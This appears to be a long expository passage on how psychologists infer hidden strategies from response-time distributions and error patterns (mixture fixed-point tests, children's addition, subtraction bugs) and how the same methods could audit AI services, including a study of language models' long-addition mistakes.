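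The third model is a small neural network that processes the image itself through a 90 × 90 pixel window. If something in the window resembles the target, the network processes the same place again. Otherwise it jumps to a random place, with no memory of the places it has already processed. A 320,000-pixel image fits about 40 such windows, so the network behaves somewhat like the random searcher with 40 patches.

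Average response times rose roughly in a straight line with image size for the person with 1,398 trials and for all three models. The slopes differed, but the difference had no clear meaning because the models' times were measured in steps and the person's in seconds, with no known conversion between them. The researchers also overlaid straight-line and square-root curves on the data, and found that the interpretation depended on scaling factors they had to choose arbitrarily.

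The shapes of the distributions were more informative. To pool images of different sizes, the researchers divided each time by the number of pixels in the image. The person's times had a dense cluster of short searches and a long tail. The random drift diffusion model matched them worst, because its shortest times increased with image size, whereas people sometimes found the target quickly even in a huge image. Its shortest times probably increased because a random sampler has to return to the target several times to gather enough evidence, and returns are rare when there are many locations. The guided version reproduced some of the lopsidedness. The neural network, which can succeed on its first glance, came closest to the person's distribution.

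Two measures of fit confirmed this order across participants. One, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the shares of searches that a person and a model have finished by the same moment. If the gap is largest when the person has finished 60% and the model 45%, the distance is 0.15. The researchers first stretched or compressed each model's time scale to fit each person as well as possible, so the distance reflected only differences in shape.

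The other measure, the marginal log-likelihood, reflects how probable a person's actual times would be if the model were right. To calculate it, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each model's output and averaged over plausible time scales. They estimated these scales from the other participants so that no model's score benefited from a scale tuned to the person being predicted.

The ranking is good evidence against the random drift diffusion model, but weaker evidence that people search as the neural network does. The comparison included only three models, and the network used the target's true position to reject wrong candidates, so it could never stop at a false target. Dividing search time by image size also assumes that search time is proportional to the number of pixels. A fixed delay of half a second would add 1.25 milliseconds per pixel for a 400-pixel image but less than 0.002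 for the largest images, which would distort the shape of the pooled distribution.

Van Valkenhoef and colleagues suggest applying the method to large AI systems but did not test it on one. They also warn that different mechanisms can produce similar distributions, as serial and parallel processes can in Sternberg's task. This is a serious problem for a hosted model, because queues can also produce many short waits and a few long ones.

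The researchers also warn that a system may use several mechanisms, which would make its response-time distribution ambiguous. An AI service that calls a tool on only some requests is one example. Psychologists can test for a mixture of two strategies without knowing what either one's distribution looks like.

### The fixed-point test

The test uses density curves, which are smoothed histograms whose height at any time shows how common responses near that time are. In 1968 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne pointed out that if several conditions mix the same two distributions in different proportions, all their density curves pass through the same point. Van Maanen, de Jong and van Rijn (2014), in *How to Assess the Existence of Competing Strategies in Cognitive Tasks*, turned this into a practical test with free software.

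The proof takes two lines. Let f and h be the density curves of the two strategies and p the share of responses that come from the first:

g(t) = p·f(t) + (1 − p)·h(t)

If f and h cross at time t₀, then g(t₀) = p·f(t₀) + (1 − p)·f(t₀) = f(t₀), whatever the value of p.

Suppose a service takes 3 seconds on average to answer directly and 5 seconds when it calls a tool. Both sets of times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 second, so the two curves cross at 4 seconds. An auditor finds three instructions that make the service call the tool on 20%, 50% and 80% of requests, respectively, and collects 1,000 replies with each. The table shows how many replies to expect in a 0.1-second window around each of three times.

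| Share of requests with a tool call | Average time | Replies near 3 s | Replies near 4 s | Replies near 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 s | 33 | 24 | 12 |
| 50% | 4.0 s | 23 | 24 | 23 |
| 80% | 4.6 s | 12 | 24 | 33 |

More tool calls mean fewer replies near 3 seconds and more near 5, but the number near 4 seconds stays the same. If the service never called a tool and the three instructions only made it slower, its times could instead follow single bell curves with the same averages of 3.4, 4.0 and 4.6 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second. Each pair of these curves would cross at a different time (3.7, 4.0 or 4.3 seconds). The auditor needs at least three conditions because two different density curves always cross somewhere.

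With real data, researchers estimate the curves for each participant, find where each pair crosses, and test whether the crossing points differ by more than chance would explain. Van Maanen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people switched between two tasks. People are slower just after a switch, and one theory is that they sometimes fail to prepare for it. The estimated crossing points were 3.4 times as probable if the true ones coincided as if they depended on the condition. This supports the theory only modestly, although a common crossing point would be unlikely without a mixture.

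*Three Boundary Conditions for Computing the Fixed-Point Property in Binary Mixture Data* (Van Maanen, Couto and Lebreton, 2016) reports that earlier work with this test found no evidence of a mixture of fast guesses and careful answers when people traded accuracy for speed. But a negative result can't rule out a mixture, because time pressure may also make the careful answers faster, and then the conditions no longer mix the same two distributions.

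Brain recordings suggest that strategies do vary within these conditions. Den Otter, Weindel and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence models for by-trial decoding of cognitive strategies from neural data*, identified an extra processing step that was common when people aimed for accuracy but also seemed to occur on some trials when they aimed for speed. People were more often right on trials with stronger signs of this step. But the researchers had no ground truth for individual trials, and a black-box auditor has no equivalent of a brain recording.

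### What breaks the test in an audit

Server load can distort these results. Suppose the auditor of the invented service runs the 80% condition in a busy hour, when every reply takes half a second longer. The curves then cross at 4.0, 4.25 and about 4.5 seconds. The auditor would see no common crossing point and might wrongly conclude that the service doesn't mix two strategies, and collecting more replies would only increase the auditor's confidence in that conclusion.

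The remedy is again to shuffle the conditions together. Load then makes the times for both strategies more variable, but it affects all three conditions alike, so the common point remains. This works only if the service doesn't change how often it calls tools when it is busy.

Shuffling can't help if the service reserves the tool for hard problems. When it calls the tool on 20% of requests, it answers many fairly hard problems directly, but at 80% it answers only the easiest directly, so its direct answers get faster. The instructions have therefore changed the two distributions as well as the proportions. In simulations by van Maanen and colleagues, evidence for a common crossing disappeared when the choice of strategy depended on how long the response would take. An auditor can reduce this problem by using questions of nearly equal difficulty.

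The test can also produce false positives. If the instructions have no effect, the three curves are identical apart from noise, and the analysis may find no difference between their crossing points. Van Maanen and colleagues therefore recommend first checking that the average times differ between all three conditions. The auditor's choice of questions can also cause a false positive by creating a mixture. Sending 20%, 50% and 80% long questions across the three conditions would produce a common crossing even if the service handled every question in the same way, because long and short questions have different time distributions.

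If the tool is very slow, the test may be unnecessary. When direct answers take about 2 seconds and tool calls about 30, a histogram already shows two separate humps. The crossing point lies in the nearly empty gap between them, so a few stray replies can move it a long way.

Even under good conditions, the test makes many mistakes. Couto, Lebreton and van Maanen (2023), in *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions*, checked it on 44 people who chose between lotteries. The researchers told them to calculate which lottery was worth more on average in some blocks and to follow their own preference in others. They treated these instructions as ground truth and mixed the recorded times in known proportions. Because people had sped up over the session, they also made control sets with constant proportions but times from the beginning, middle and end.

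The researchers measured how often the test scored a set with changing proportions higher than a control set. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the best average they found was 64%. When the changing proportions coincided with the speeding-up, the figure fell to between 42% and 44%, which they judged no better than chance. Drifting server speeds could likewise keep the test from detecting changing proportions in an audit.

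An auditor could collect thousands of replies, which would give much smoother curves than the 40 trials per person that Couto and colleagues drew for each condition. The auditor can also apply the test to measurements other than time, because the proof holds for any measurement. The number of reasoning tokens is a good candidate, since a queue delays tokens without adding any. If a service answers some requests after brief reasoning and others after long reasoning, the distributions of token counts should share a crossing point too, provided that the service reports the counts accurately.

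## Children's addition: counting, recall and the problem of mixed strategies

For about fifteen years, most psychologists believed that young children solve small sums in one way, by counting up from the larger number. Average response times fitted this account very well, but the children used this strategy for only about a third of their answers. The psychologists had averaged response times across different strategies, and someone timing an AI service could easily make the same mistake.

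### A slope of 410 milliseconds

In 1972 Groen and Parkman gave first-graders sums no harder than 5 + 4 and had them press a button labelled with the answer. The smaller number predicted the response times best. Each extra unit in that number added about 410 milliseconds, so Groen and Parkman inferred that a child solves 2 + 4 by starting at 4 and counting "5, 6". Children answered sums of two equal numbers, such as 3 + 3, faster, and the times hardly grew with the numbers, which suggested that they knew these answers by heart. *Some counting models for first grade performance data on simple addition facts*, a forerunner of this work, reports that first-graders made too few mistakes to analyse, so mistakes were little help in testing the counting explanation.

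Adults' times rose by only 20 milliseconds per unit. Groen and Parkman thought this was too fast for counting and concluded that adults recall the answers. According to *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013), Groen and Parkman suggested that the slope arises because adults fail to recall the answer on about 5% of trials and count instead. If adults count as slowly as first-graders on those trials, at 410 milliseconds per unit, the average slope is 0.05 × 410, or about 20 milliseconds per unit.

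### Five strategies behind one line

In 1987, Siegler tested the account of children's counting by timing children from kindergarten to second grade and asking them how they had solved the sums. When he averaged all the times, he got the familiar straight line. But the children described five strategies, including recall and counting from one, and most used at least three. They reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials.

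Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, describes how he then sorted the solution times by the strategy children reported. On trials where children said they had counted up from the larger number, the counting model explained 86% of the variation in solution times, more than it did for the whole data set. For each of the other reported strategies, it explained less than 40%.

Average response times can rise linearly with the smaller number, as they would if children counted up from the larger one, even if no child does so. Suppose, for example, that children either recall an answer in 1 second or use a slow method that always takes 5 seconds, and that they need the slow method more often when the smaller number is larger.

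| Smaller number | Share of slow answers | Average time | Counting model: 1 s + 0.4 s per count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 2 | 20% | 1.8 s | 1.8 s |
| 3 | 30% | 2.2 s | 2.2 s |
| 4 | 40% | 2.6 s | 2.6 s |

The counting model fits the averages perfectly, although no answer takes close to 2 seconds and larger numbers change only how often each method is used, not how long it takes.

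Adults mix strategies too, even on tasks that look simpler than addition. In *Symbolic Number Ordering and its Underlying Strategies Examined Through Self-Reports* (2021), people judged whether three numbers were in order. They reported recall on 45% of trials, breaking the problem into parts on 40% and arithmetic on 10%. They reported all three strategies in every condition, so each average response time combined trials solved in different ways.

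### Do adults recall small sums or count very fast?

The adult slope could have two explanations other than Groen and Parkman's. Adults may recall the answer on every trial but take longer to do so for larger sums, or they may still count, but so quickly after years of practice that each step takes only about 20 milliseconds.

Barrouillet and Thevenot argued that adults solve small sums by counting rapidly along a mental sequence of numbers. They analysed the response times of 91 students who had solved each of the 16 sums from 1 + 1 to 4 + 4 six times. When the two numbers differed, increasing either one by 1 added about 20 milliseconds. Barrouillet and Thevenot found this hard to reconcile with recall, because 4 + 1 took longer than 3 + 1 and it is difficult to see why anyone would remember it less well. Counting at this rate would be about twice as fast as the memory scanning that Sternberg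 measured, which took 38 milliseconds per digit.

The average slope again hid differences between students. For 15 of the 91, response times barely increased with either number, and Barrouillet and Thevenot took these students to be recalling the answers. Students with a low working-memory span, who could hold relatively little in mind at once, had an average slope of 26 milliseconds per unit of the sum, compared with 8 milliseconds for those with a high span.

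Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, defended the view that adults recall simple sums. They proposed that seeing 3 + 4 also activates similar facts, such as 3 + 5, which compete with the right answer. Large numbers seem more alike than small ones, so larger sums face stronger competition and take longer to recall. Chen and Campbell ran an existing computer simulation of this process on the 12 sums of two different numbers up to 4. The simulated times had a correlation of 0.964 with the average times of 51 adults from a 2016 experiment by Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet. Recall without counting can therefore produce the rising line, although the simulation did not reproduce the adults' extra speed on sums that included a 1.

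Uittenhove and colleagues argued that fast counting works only for numbers up to 4, because people can attend to about four things at once. Their data seemed to support this limit, since response times rose by 46 milliseconds per unit of the sum for pairs of different numbers up to 4, but did not rise significantly for slightly larger problems. Chen and Campbell replied that sums totalling 9 or 10 are unusually easy and had hidden the rise. Up to a total of 8, times rose in a nearly straight line past the supposed limit. If people were counting, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 should also take equal time, since both need five steps, but the 51 adults were 48 milliseconds faster on 1 + 4.

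The best evidence against the idea that adults add by counting quickly comes from practice experiments. If adults use one counting procedure for all small sums, practising 4 + 3 should also make them faster at 3 + 2. Chen and Campbell review experiments that found no such transfer. The method could detect transfer, since practising some sums with zero made people faster at other sums with zero, and practising some alphabet-counting problems, such as B + 5 = G, made people faster at other problems of that kind.

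Other experiments favour a step-by-step process. Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017), in *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, had 30 adults slide a finger to the answer on a line running from 0 to 10. They first moved towards the larger number and then turned towards the answer. In sums such as 5 + 1 and 5 + 2, each extra unit delayed the turn by about 52 milliseconds. This is hard to explain if the answer comes to mind all at once. But people had to answer on a number line, which may have encouraged them to add by imagining movement along one.

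### What brain imaging adds

Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues (2023), in *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, used brain scans to test whether older people recall the answers to small sums or just count faster, which response times could not show. They scanned 128 people, from 8-year-olds to adults, who solved the sums silently and pressed a button when they had the answer. Many 8- and 9-year-olds still count. The brain regions that respond to the size of a sum in young children should stop doing so in older people if older people recall the answers, but should keep responding if they have only become faster at counting.

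The older participants' times rose less steeply with the size of the sum, but a brain region called the intraparietal sulcus responded to size more strongly in them than in the youngest group. This happened only when both numbers were 4 or less, as the fast-counting theory predicts. The researchers knew of no other theory that predicted a difference at 4, so the result supports fast counting, but it doesn't show the steps themselves. A region that responds to size might also be active during recall, because competition between memories depends on how close the answers are in size.

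Recent work on multiplication lends some support to competition. Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi (2025), in *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network in the solution of complex multiplication*, counted how many facts in the times tables shared a digit with problems such as 3 × 17. When they left out multiples of 10 and 11, which people can solve by a rule, problem size explained 7.9% of the variation in response times and the number of overlapping facts explained another 13.7%. Adults may add and multiply differently, so these results cannot settle the argument about addition. *Neural Basis of Simple Arithmetic Processing in a Native and Second Language* (2026) still describes the cause of the size effect as debated.

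### Why the slope cannot decide

Occasional slow counting, constant fast counting and recall with competition can all produce a slope of 20 milliseconds. The full distribution of response times can help distinguish the first explanation from the other two. If adults count slowly on 5% of trials, larger sums should stretch the slow tail and hardly move the median. If they count fast or face competition on every trial, the median should rise as well. Fast counting and competition would still be hard to tell apart. The fixed-point test for mixtures does not apply directly, because counted answers take longer for larger sums.

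Fitting a more precise curve doesn't help much either. For the sums of different numbers that Barrouillet and Thevenot used, the total and its square correlate at 0.99, so a straight line and a curve make nearly the same predictions. Experiments also differ on which feature of a sum best predicts its response time. Barrouillet and Thevenot found that it was the total, while Pinheiro-Chagas and colleagues found that it was the smaller number. In *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues (2016) analyzed data from 513 users of an arithmetic game and found that the best predictor for sums of two different numbers was the square root of their product.

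Mistakes can mislead in the same way. In Siegler's theory of learning, each answer a child gives, right or wrong, strengthens the link between that answer and the problem. A child who works out 8 × 4 by repeated addition may add one 4 too few and get 28, or one too many and get 36. Siegler reports that children make the same kinds of mistakes when they recall answers. The same pattern of errors can therefore continue after a child has stopped using the strategy that first produced it.

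### Asking people how they did it

Siegler used the response times to check the children's reports. If the children had been guessing how they solved each problem, the counting model should have fitted the trials they labelled as counting no better than the others. The large gap between 86% and less than 40% is good evidence that the reports were mostly right, though it doesn't show that every report was.

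Individual reports can be wrong. In a later study, Siegler and Jenkins gave 4- and 5-year-olds seven sums a day for about 30 sessions, filmed them and asked after each sum how they had solved it. Seven of the nine children discovered that they could count up from the larger number. Some of them said they had counted from one, although they had audibly started at the larger number.

Adults' reports of their strategies are least useful for the dispute about small sums. Supporters of the fast-counting theory say that such counting would be too quick to notice, so people would report it as recall. Slow counting is easier to notice, but researchers have to ask about it at the right time. Uittenhove and colleagues asked only after people had solved every sum six times. Chen and Campbell object that someone who counted in the first few rounds could have learned the answer before being asked.

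That delay could have created much of the slope. In the same data, people reported methods other than recall on about 22% of sums totalling 7, and these trials raised the average time by roughly 250 milliseconds. These answers therefore took about 250 / 0.22, or 1,100, milliseconds longer than recall on average. If their share grew by only about 4 percentage points per unit, that would produce the whole slope of 46 milliseconds.

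Asking during the task may interfere with the thinking the question is meant to reveal. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* (2023) reports a reassuring result. People who checked sums such as 7 + 4 = 12 gave very similar reports whether the researchers asked after every trial or once at the end. When people had to do a second task at the same time, however, fewer said they had counted and more said they had recalled the answer.

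In *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic*, Hubber, Gilmore and Cragg (2014) told adults which strategy to use while they kept track of flashing boxes. A harder version of the box task slowed both counting and recall, but it slowed counting more. The size of the slowdown may still not show which strategy a person normally uses when free to choose, because the extra load may itself make them switch from counting to recall.

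### Scoring answers, times and confidence together

Psychologists who study decisions have a more formal way of comparing strategies. Andreas Glöckner's multiple-measure maximum likelihood method, for which *Multiple-Measure Strategy Classification* gives the computer code, asks how probable a person's choices, response times and confidence ratings would be under each strategy:

L = P(choices) × P(times) × P(confidence)

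If a strategy correctly predicts m of n choices on one type of problem, and people depart from it at random with probability ε, then

P(choices) = [n! / (m!(n − m)!)] × (1 − ε)^m × ε^(n − m)

For response times, the method first takes logarithms, which makes the usual long-tailed distribution more symmetrical. It assumes that the results follow a bell curve with mean μ + R·t, where t is the strategy's prediction of how slow this problem should be compared with the others, and R measures how strongly the person's times follow such predictions. P(times) is the product of the curve's heights at the observed values. The method uses a similar but separate curve for confidence ratings. For each strategy, a computer finds the values of ε, μ, R and the curves' widths that maximize L. The method then selects the strategy with the highest L after a penalty for extra adjustable values.

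The extra measures help distinguish two strategies that predict the same choices. Suppose each predicts 9 out of 10 choices correctly, so the choices favour neither. One response time is half a standard deviation from the first strategy's prediction and two standard deviations from the second's. If both strategies predict normally distributed times with the same standard deviation, the ratio of the two curves' heights at that time is e^((2² − 0.5²)/2), which favours the first strategy by about 6.5 to 1.

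Multiplying is again valid only if the measures are independent, but a hard problem may make someone both slow and unsure. The method also assumes that each person uses one strategy and makes random errors, so it would have misdescribed most of Siegler's children. Davis-Stober and Brown (2011), in *A shift in strategy or "error"?*, extended strategy classification to let a person use several strategies with different probabilities.

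Any such method also works better on problems for which the candidate strategies make clearly different predictions. Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011) developed a way to find such problems in *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making*. In children's addition, 9 + 1 is a better choice than 5 + 5. Counting from one takes ten counts for both problems, but counting up from 9 takes one count and counting up from 5 takes five.

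Mistry, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling latent cognitive, metacognitive, strategic, and affective processes underlying children's problem-solving*, estimated the strategy on every trial for 105 second- and third-graders. Their model assumes that a child first tries to recall the answer. If nothing has come to mind after a certain time, the child keeps trying, starts counting or breaks the sum into easier parts. The model's estimates of which sums led to which strategies correlated at 0.89 with the children's reports. Its estimates of which children preferred which strategies matched the reports much less well, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The children's reports on two different sets of problems agreed at only 0.28, so they were a poor standard for judging the model.

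### Repeating a single question

The pattern in the invented table of children's times can also appear in an AI service that either answers directly in 1 second or calls a tool and takes 5. Suppose it calls the tool on 10% of 10-digit sums, 20% of 20-digit sums, and so on up to 40%. Its average time rises by 0.4 seconds for every ten digits. A model that wrote four extra reasoning tokens per digit, at 100 tokens per second, would produce the same line. An auditor who varied the length of the sums and looked only at averages would probably conclude that the service was reasoning.

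Sending one 30-digit sum 100 times would expose the mistake. About 70 replies would arrive after about 1 second and 30 after about 5, with almost none near the average of 2.2. Psychologists can't easily do this with people, who soon remember the answer, but a model starts afresh with each separate request unless the service has stored its earlier reply. The auditor should repeat the test on several sums, since the service may treat sums of the same length differently.

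Detecting a rare strategy requires many repetitions. If the service uses a tool on 5% of requests, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 repetitions will use it (0.95^20). With 100 repetitions, the chance falls to 0.6%. When response times with and without the tool overlap, the auditor can often estimate how frequently the service uses the tool on a question more reliably than whether it used the tool for any one reply.

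Where the service returns records of its tool calls, the auditor can use them to sort replies by strategy, as Siegler used the children's reports. If a response-time model based on reasoning fits well for replies without a recorded call and badly for the others, the service is probably mixing strategies. These records are better evidence than an AI model's own account of how it did the arithmetic. The auditor should collect them under the same settings as the rest of the audit, because a tighter limit on reasoning might lead the service to call its tools more often.

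An auditor could also adapt Glöckner's method by replacing confidence with the reported number of reasoning tokens. The token count and the response time are not independent, so it would be safer to score the count first and then calculate the probability of the response time given that count.

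## Arithmetic mistakes made by pupils and by language models

First-graders made too few mistakes on small sums for psychologists to learn much from their errors. Older pupils who are learning to subtract larger numbers make many more, and their wrong answers often follow a rule. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton called these rules bugs, after the faults in computer programs. A bug is a small change to the correct procedure, such as a missing step, and it predicts the exact wrong answers a pupil will give. Researchers at Google have since looked for similar patterns in the sums that language models get wrong.

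### One faulty rule

Pupils with the most common subtraction bug take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. For 42 − 18, they work out 8 − 2 = 6 and 4 − 1 = 3, and write 36 instead of 24. They still get 58 − 23 right, because both top digits are larger.

Other bugs appear only when a pupil has to borrow from a zero. In 507 − 28, the 7 is too small to subtract 8 from, and the tens digit is 0. Some pupils add ten to the 7 without taking one from the zero. They get 17 − 8 = 9 in the units, borrow properly from the 5 for the tens, and write 489. Others skip over the zero and take one from the 5. They then have to borrow from the same digit again for the tens, and write 389.

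| Problem | Correct | Smaller from larger | Skips the zero's step | Passes over the zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 23 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 42 − 18 | 24 | 36 | 24 | 24 |
| 507 − 28 | 479 | 521 | 489 | 389 |
| 305 − 117 | 188 | 212 | 198 | 98 |

A researcher diagnoses a pupil by comparing the pupil's answers with each column. A pupil who writes 35, 36, 521 and 212 is probably taking the smaller digit from the larger. The first problem does not help with the diagnosis, and the second identifies only one of the bugs. The last two give a different answer for every procedure.

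Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a pupil whose teacher had thought for much of the school year that his mistakes were random. Whenever a column added up to 10 or more, he wrote down the 1 that he should have carried and forgot the other digit. In a word problem, he added 2,975 miles and 1,828 miles and got 3,191. This rule produces every digit of his answer: 5 + 8 = 13 gives a 1, 7 + 2 gives 9, 9 + 8 = 17 gives a 1, and 2 + 1 gives 3. The teacher had seen only the final answer and concluded that the pupil had trouble with word problems too.

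A match of this kind is a strong error signature. Suppose a test has five problems on which a bug predicts a wrong answer, and a pupil who makes random mistakes would give each predicted answer one time in ten. The chance of that pupil matching all five is 1 in 100,000. Trying 134 different diagnoses on the same test raises the chance of an accidental match to at most about 1 in 750. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, used a similar argument when they required a bug to reproduce a pupil's answers to an entire test before they would say that the pupil had it.

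### Bugs that change overnight

VanLehn (1983) reports in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* that bugs explained the work of only some pupils when Debuggy, a program written by Burton, analysed 1,147 subtraction tests. Debuggy compared each test with a catalogue of bugs and combinations of bugs, and allowed for occasional slips, the careless mistakes that even experts make.

| Debuggy's result | Tests | Share |
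|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 112 | 10% |
| Slips only | 239 | 21% |
| One or more bugs | 375 | 33% |
| No diagnosis | 421 | 37% |

Debuggy therefore diagnosed slightly fewer than half of the pupils whose mistakes were more than slips. The most common diagnosis, taking the smaller digit from the larger as the only systematic error, accounted for 103 of the 375. But there were 134 different diagnoses, and 99 of them fitted only one pupil each.

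The catalogue was also incomplete. VanLehn wrote another program that learned subtraction from a series of lessons and improvised when it got stuck. Its mistakes led VanLehn to add 44 bugs to the catalogue. Six of these then turned up in the pupils' tests, even though VanLehn and two other analysts had already examined the tests thoroughly and thought they had found nearly everything. Someone auditing an AI service should expect the list of candidate strategies to be incomplete too.

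The biggest surprise was how quickly bugs changed. In one experiment, 67 pupils took two closely matched tests on consecutive days, with no teaching in between. Thirty-five made no mistakes or only slips on both days. Of the other 32, only three had the same bugs both times.

Brown and VanLehn had predicted this kind of change in 1980, when they had only anecdotal evidence. They proposed that a pupil who reaches a step that seems impossible, such as taking one from a zero, improvises a way around it. The pupil may improvise differently each time, even though the gap in their knowledge stays the same, and so might answer 507 − 28 with 489 on Monday and 389 on Tuesday. VanLehn's data partly support this account. Twelve of the 32 pupils got stuck at the same step on both days but dealt with it differently. Another 13 got stuck at a step on only one of the days, which the theory doesn't explain,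 and VanLehn could not analyse another four.

Brown and VanLehn also expected pupils to pause when they first got stuck, which would have linked errors to response times. They had built equipment to record these pauses but had no results to report. They warned that pupils also pause for other reasons, such as counting to work out a simple subtraction.

Later researchers were less confident in diagnosing pupils from their errors. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, note that several diagnostic programs had failed on about half of the children. They also compared error patterns with a fuller clinical assessment of what children knew and found no relationship.

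Even a perfect diagnosis leaves the underlying process uncertain. VanLehn calls bugs a notation for systematic errors, not an explanation of them, and gives an example from correct subtraction. To borrow across several zeros, a pupil could treat each zero as a new borrowing problem inside the previous one. Or the pupil could move left, adding ten to each zero until reaching a digit that isn't zero, and then move right, taking one from each. The pupil would write the same digits in the same order either way. To choose between the two procedures, VanLehn had to argue from how schools divide subtraction into lessons.

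### Ten thousand sums for each model

Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google looked for patterns in the mistakes language models make when adding two numbers (*AI-rithmetic*, February 2026). For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 random pairs of numbers and asked each model, "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except when a model could run code. Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits, although they sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

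Bie and colleagues sorted most of the mistakes into two classes. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted left or right. For example, the correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but if the first number shifts one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. They counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by a shift of up to ten places in either direction. There are 20 such shifts and about a million possible six-digit openings, so a random answer would match one about 0.002% of the time.

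The other class, close-carry errors, occurs in columns whose sum is close to 10, the smallest sum that requires a carry. In 462 + 231, the tens digits add up to 9, so the answer is 693. A model that carries anyway writes 793. In 462 + 241, the tens digits add up to 10, so the answer is 703, and a model that fails to carry writes 603. Bie and colleagues read each answer from left to right and classified it by its first wrong digit.

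The two classes together explained most of every model's mistakes:

| Model | Digits per token | Mistakes explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close-carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mainly misaligned the numbers. A close-carry error usually changes only a few digits, whereas a misalignment can make digits wrong throughout the answer. For most models, a histogram of the distance between wrong and correct answers therefore had two peaks. Some of the remaining mistakes were runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct one and sometimes ran to thousands of digits.

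These percentages are not comparable with a diagnosis of a pupil. A bug has to predict which problems the pupil will get wrong and what the pupil will write. Bie and colleagues' classes describe a mistake after the model has made it, and have to fit only its first six digits or its first wrong digit. Still, chance would not produce percentages this high. About 9.5% of columns in a long random sum add up to 9, including any carry from the right, and another 9.5% add up to 10. If the first wrong digit were random, only about 2% of mistakes would count as close-carry errors. More than half of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close-carry errors, so a typical mistake is evidence, by at least 25 to 1, of some difficulty with carrying rather than random typing errors.

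Bie and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. The developers have since released several newer generations, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, whose reasoning a user can't switch off. A model that writes out the columns before answering may make fewer mistakes or different ones. The study doesn't separate answers that followed hidden reasoning from those that didn't. An auditor can reuse the method on a current model but should measure the error rates again.

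### A rhythm of three digits

GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Bie and colleagues traced this pattern to the model's tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens. It splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so a number whose length is not a multiple of three ends in a shorter token. A 31-digit number, for example, becomes ten tokens of three digits and one of a single digit.

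To look for the same rhythm in other models, the researchers took each model's rate of misalignment errors at different lengths and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a fluctuating curve into regular cycles. A three-digit cycle stood out for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 but was absent for Gemini and Gemma, which use a separate token for each digit.

The size of the shift also fits this explanation. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned two numbers, they most often shifted one by three places, while Gemini and Gemma usually shifted it by one. In both cases, the typical shift was the length of one full token.

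Bie and colleagues worked out how Claude's tokeniser splits numbers without having access to it. They sent numbers of different lengths to Anthropic's token-counting service and found that the count rose by one for every three digits, rounding up. An auditor can use the same method and then check whether a service's mistakes follow the pattern expected from how it splits numbers.

Bie and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may come from mixing tokens of different lengths rather than from long tokens themselves, because the models that read one digit at a time made more misalignment errors overall. They also cite an experiment by Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse, who improved GPT-4's accuracy by adding separators that grouped the digits from the right. This is better evidence that tokenisation plays a role than the rhythm alone, because Singh and Strouse changed the grouping without changing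 the sum.

Such effects are a reason to suspect that the model did the sum itself, because a Python interpreter adds 31-digit numbers as reliably as 30-digit ones. But the evidence is not conclusive, since a model that uses an interpreter still has to copy the numbers into its program, and tokenisation could affect copying too.

### Independent mistakes

A longer sum offers more opportunities for a close-carry error. Bie and colleagues tested a simple model in which each borderline column goes wrong with the same probability p, regardless of what happened in the others. If a sum has n such columns and the model makes no other kind of mistake,

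P(correct) = (1 − p)^n

About one column in five is borderline, so a 30-digit sum has about six and a 100-digit sum about 20. The formula then gives these accuracies:

| Chance of error per borderline column | 30 digits (n = 6) | 75 digits (n = 15) | 100 digits (n = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 86% | 82% |
| 5% | 74% | 46% | 36% |

Accuracy could fall with length for many other reasons, so the researchers also examined where the first close-carry error occurred. They selected sums with exactly 15 borderline columns and chose p for each AI model to match its overall error rate. If the mistakes are independent, the probability that the first one comes after i correct borderline columns is p(1 − p)^i. With p = 5%, an answer has a 5% chance of going wrong at the first borderline column but only a 2.4% chance of first going wrong at the fifteenth, because the model has to get the previous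 14 right.

The observed positions were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last borderline column, and they were generally more accurate on the final digits of a sum. The chance of a mistake therefore isn't quite the same in every column.

The models differ from a pupil with a stable bug, who makes the same mistake every time the faulty rule applies. In the independent-error model, where a mistake could happen is predictable, but whether it happens is a matter of chance, as with a slip. An auditor could test this further by sending the same sum 100 times. A fixed faulty rule should produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, while independent slips should produce different ones.

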